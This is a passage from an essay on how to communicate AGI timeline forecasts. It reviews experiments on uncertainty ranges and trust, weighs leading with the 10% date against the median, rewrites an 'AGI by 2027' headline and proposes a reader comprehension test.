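Forecasters may leave out a range because they fear looking incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on how stating uncertainty affects trust. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range, and a third saw the estimate with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

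| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with the vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. In the fifth, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust.

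The safest way to present a range seems to be to give a central figure and write out both ends. In the third experiment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly lower trust in the number. Trust fell significantly when the same range was written as "±99,000" or given without the central estimate.

These experiments were about the present and the past, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also tested a short-term prediction. In May 2020, some of the study's 2,309 British participants saw a prediction of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding "range between 371 and 1081" did not lower trust in the number or its source, while adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number. However, the range did not make the prediction seem more uncertain,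 so many participants may have skipped over it.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that ranges suggest honesty and competence to 25–49% of people, but dishonesty or incompetence to 8–20%.

Ranges for AGI are also far wider than the COVID-19 range, whose upper end was about three times its lower end. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder, for example, ran from 2027 to 2070. Readers might correctly conclude that he doesn't know when it will arrive, and some loss of trust is appropriate when the evidence is weak.

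Stating a range may protect trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research by Batteux and colleagues in which people were told how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than they had been told. Trust in the government representative fell less among those whose first message had mentioned uncertainty. This is a strong reason for AGI forecasters to give a range, since their central date may well pass without AGI.

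### Which date to lead with

A headline has room for one or two dates. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development want to lead with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of existing and treat it as the deadline for a treaty. They argue that the stakes are too high to plan around the median date. If astronomers saw a 10% chance that aliens would land this year, governments would not wait until the chance reached 50%.

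Forecasters also disagree less about early dates than late ones, as the AI Futures Project's August forecasts showed. If a headline gives the date by which a forecaster sees a 10% chance, that date therefore depends less on whose forecast is used.

One objection is that the forecasts behind the 10% date rest on weak definitions. In 2026 these campaigners used a combined forecast from several prediction sites. One of its questions tests for "weak" AGI with a Turing test (passing for human in conversation), a school mathematics exam, a set of language puzzles and an old video game. A critic pointed out that a company could train one system to do all four that might be useless at anything else. Defenders replied that the rules require a single unified system, which would have to be general. But the rules forbid joining separate systems together and do not clearly forbid training one system for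 the test, so the 10% date might be for something harmless.

Even with a good definition of AGI, the chance that it arrives differs from the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If the headline gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving, someone who thinks its arrival would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe would put the overall chance of an AGI catastrophe at 2%, which may still justify a treaty.

The choice of 10% is also arbitrary. Ignoring side effects, a precaution that would prevent a loss is worth taking if:

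probability of the loss > cost of the precaution ÷ size of the loss

Easy precautions, such as making an emergency plan, may be worth taking at a probability of 1%, and very demanding ones only at a higher probability. Some precautions also have to start early. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, talks have to begin five years before the deadline.

The objection most relevant to wording is that readers may take the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as a prediction that it will arrive by then, as newspapers did with the year in *AI 2027*. If campaigners announce a 10% chance of AGI within the year for five years in a row, and every forecast is sound, there is still a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that AGI arrives in none of those years. Many people would then remember the forecasts as five false alarms.

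Leading with the median has a drawback too, because "AGI in 2033" can sound as if nothing will happen before then. Giving both dates with their probabilities is better than giving either alone. If there is room for only one figure, the writer could choose the one most relevant to the reader's decision. A student choosing a four-year degree, for example, needs to know the chance of AGI by graduation more than either date.

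### Rewriting "AGI by 2027"

The invented forecaster from earlier, whose most likely year is 2027, could easily end up in a headline as "AGI by 2027". Suppose her name is Ruth Hall and she also gives AGI a 90% chance by 2060. A fuller version might read:

> Ruth Hall, an AI researcher at a university, thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by the middle of 2027, about a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060. A 10% chance is the same as the chance of picking the one rotten egg from a box of ten at random. By AGI she means AI that anyone can buy and that does every desk job as well as a good professional. She gave these dates in December 2026, in a survey that asked for a date to match each probability, assuming that governments do not slow AI down. The dates are her own judgment, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

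The text has "the end of 2030" because her exact median, August 2030, would suggest more precision than she has. Some of the other choices have better support than others:

| Addition | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages instead of "likely" | Numbers beside words reduced misreadings in Budescu and colleagues' experiment | Percentages attached to AGI dates |
| Definition | "Likely" seemed to mean more for a vaguer climate event | Whether one sentence changes what readers imagine |
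| Three dates | A central figure with a range cost little trust in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments | Whether readers understand a range that spans decades |
| Name and "her own judgment" | Reactions to Evan Hubinger's post, which are anecdotal | Whether readers stop taking the number for a measurement |
| Question and condition | Westwood and colleagues' participants confused two kinds of percentage | Whether readers notice the condition |
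| No track record | Vague caveats lowered trust in numbers | Whether a specific caveat does the same |
| Comparison | Odds and examples together changed extinction estimates enormously | Whether a comparison makes answers more accurate |

The comparison is the riskiest addition. A writer could truthfully say that 10% is about ten times an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, but that would make the arrival of AGI sound like a death. The egg comparison is milder, though it still suggests that AGI is bad. A comparison to drawing a red ball from a bag would be neutral, but easier to forget.

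The text is also more than 100 words long, and many people will read only the headline. A headline such as "Researcher sees 10% chance of AGI by mid-2027, 50% by end of 2030" would keep the most important parts but lose the definition and the condition.

### Trying it on readers

A press officer could begin by asking ten people to read the text and explain it in their own words, which would reveal the worst misunderstandings in an afternoon. To find out whether the rewrite is better than the original, they could randomly assign people to read "AGI by 2027", the new headline or the full text, and then ask:

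- Does Hall think AGI will probably exist by the end of 2027? (No.)
- What chance does she give that it will not exist by the end of 2030? (About 50%.)
- Is her 10% a chance, or the share of jobs that AI will do? (A chance.)
- Would AI that could do half of all desk jobs count as AGI? (No.)
- What could governments do that would make her dates no longer apply? (Slow AI down.)

Every question needs a "the text doesn't say" option, because people who saw only a headline cannot know all the answers, and their lucky guesses would otherwise count as understanding. With about 150 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who answer a question correctly. Testing each addition separately would require another group for each version that leaves something out.

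In the survey, the press officer should ask readers what Hall thinks before asking what they think, because their own opinions can influence how they interpret hers. The press officer should also score the two answers separately, since a reader can understand the forecast as Hall meant it and still think she is wrong. A week later, the press officer could ask the same people which date they remember and what Hall said about it.
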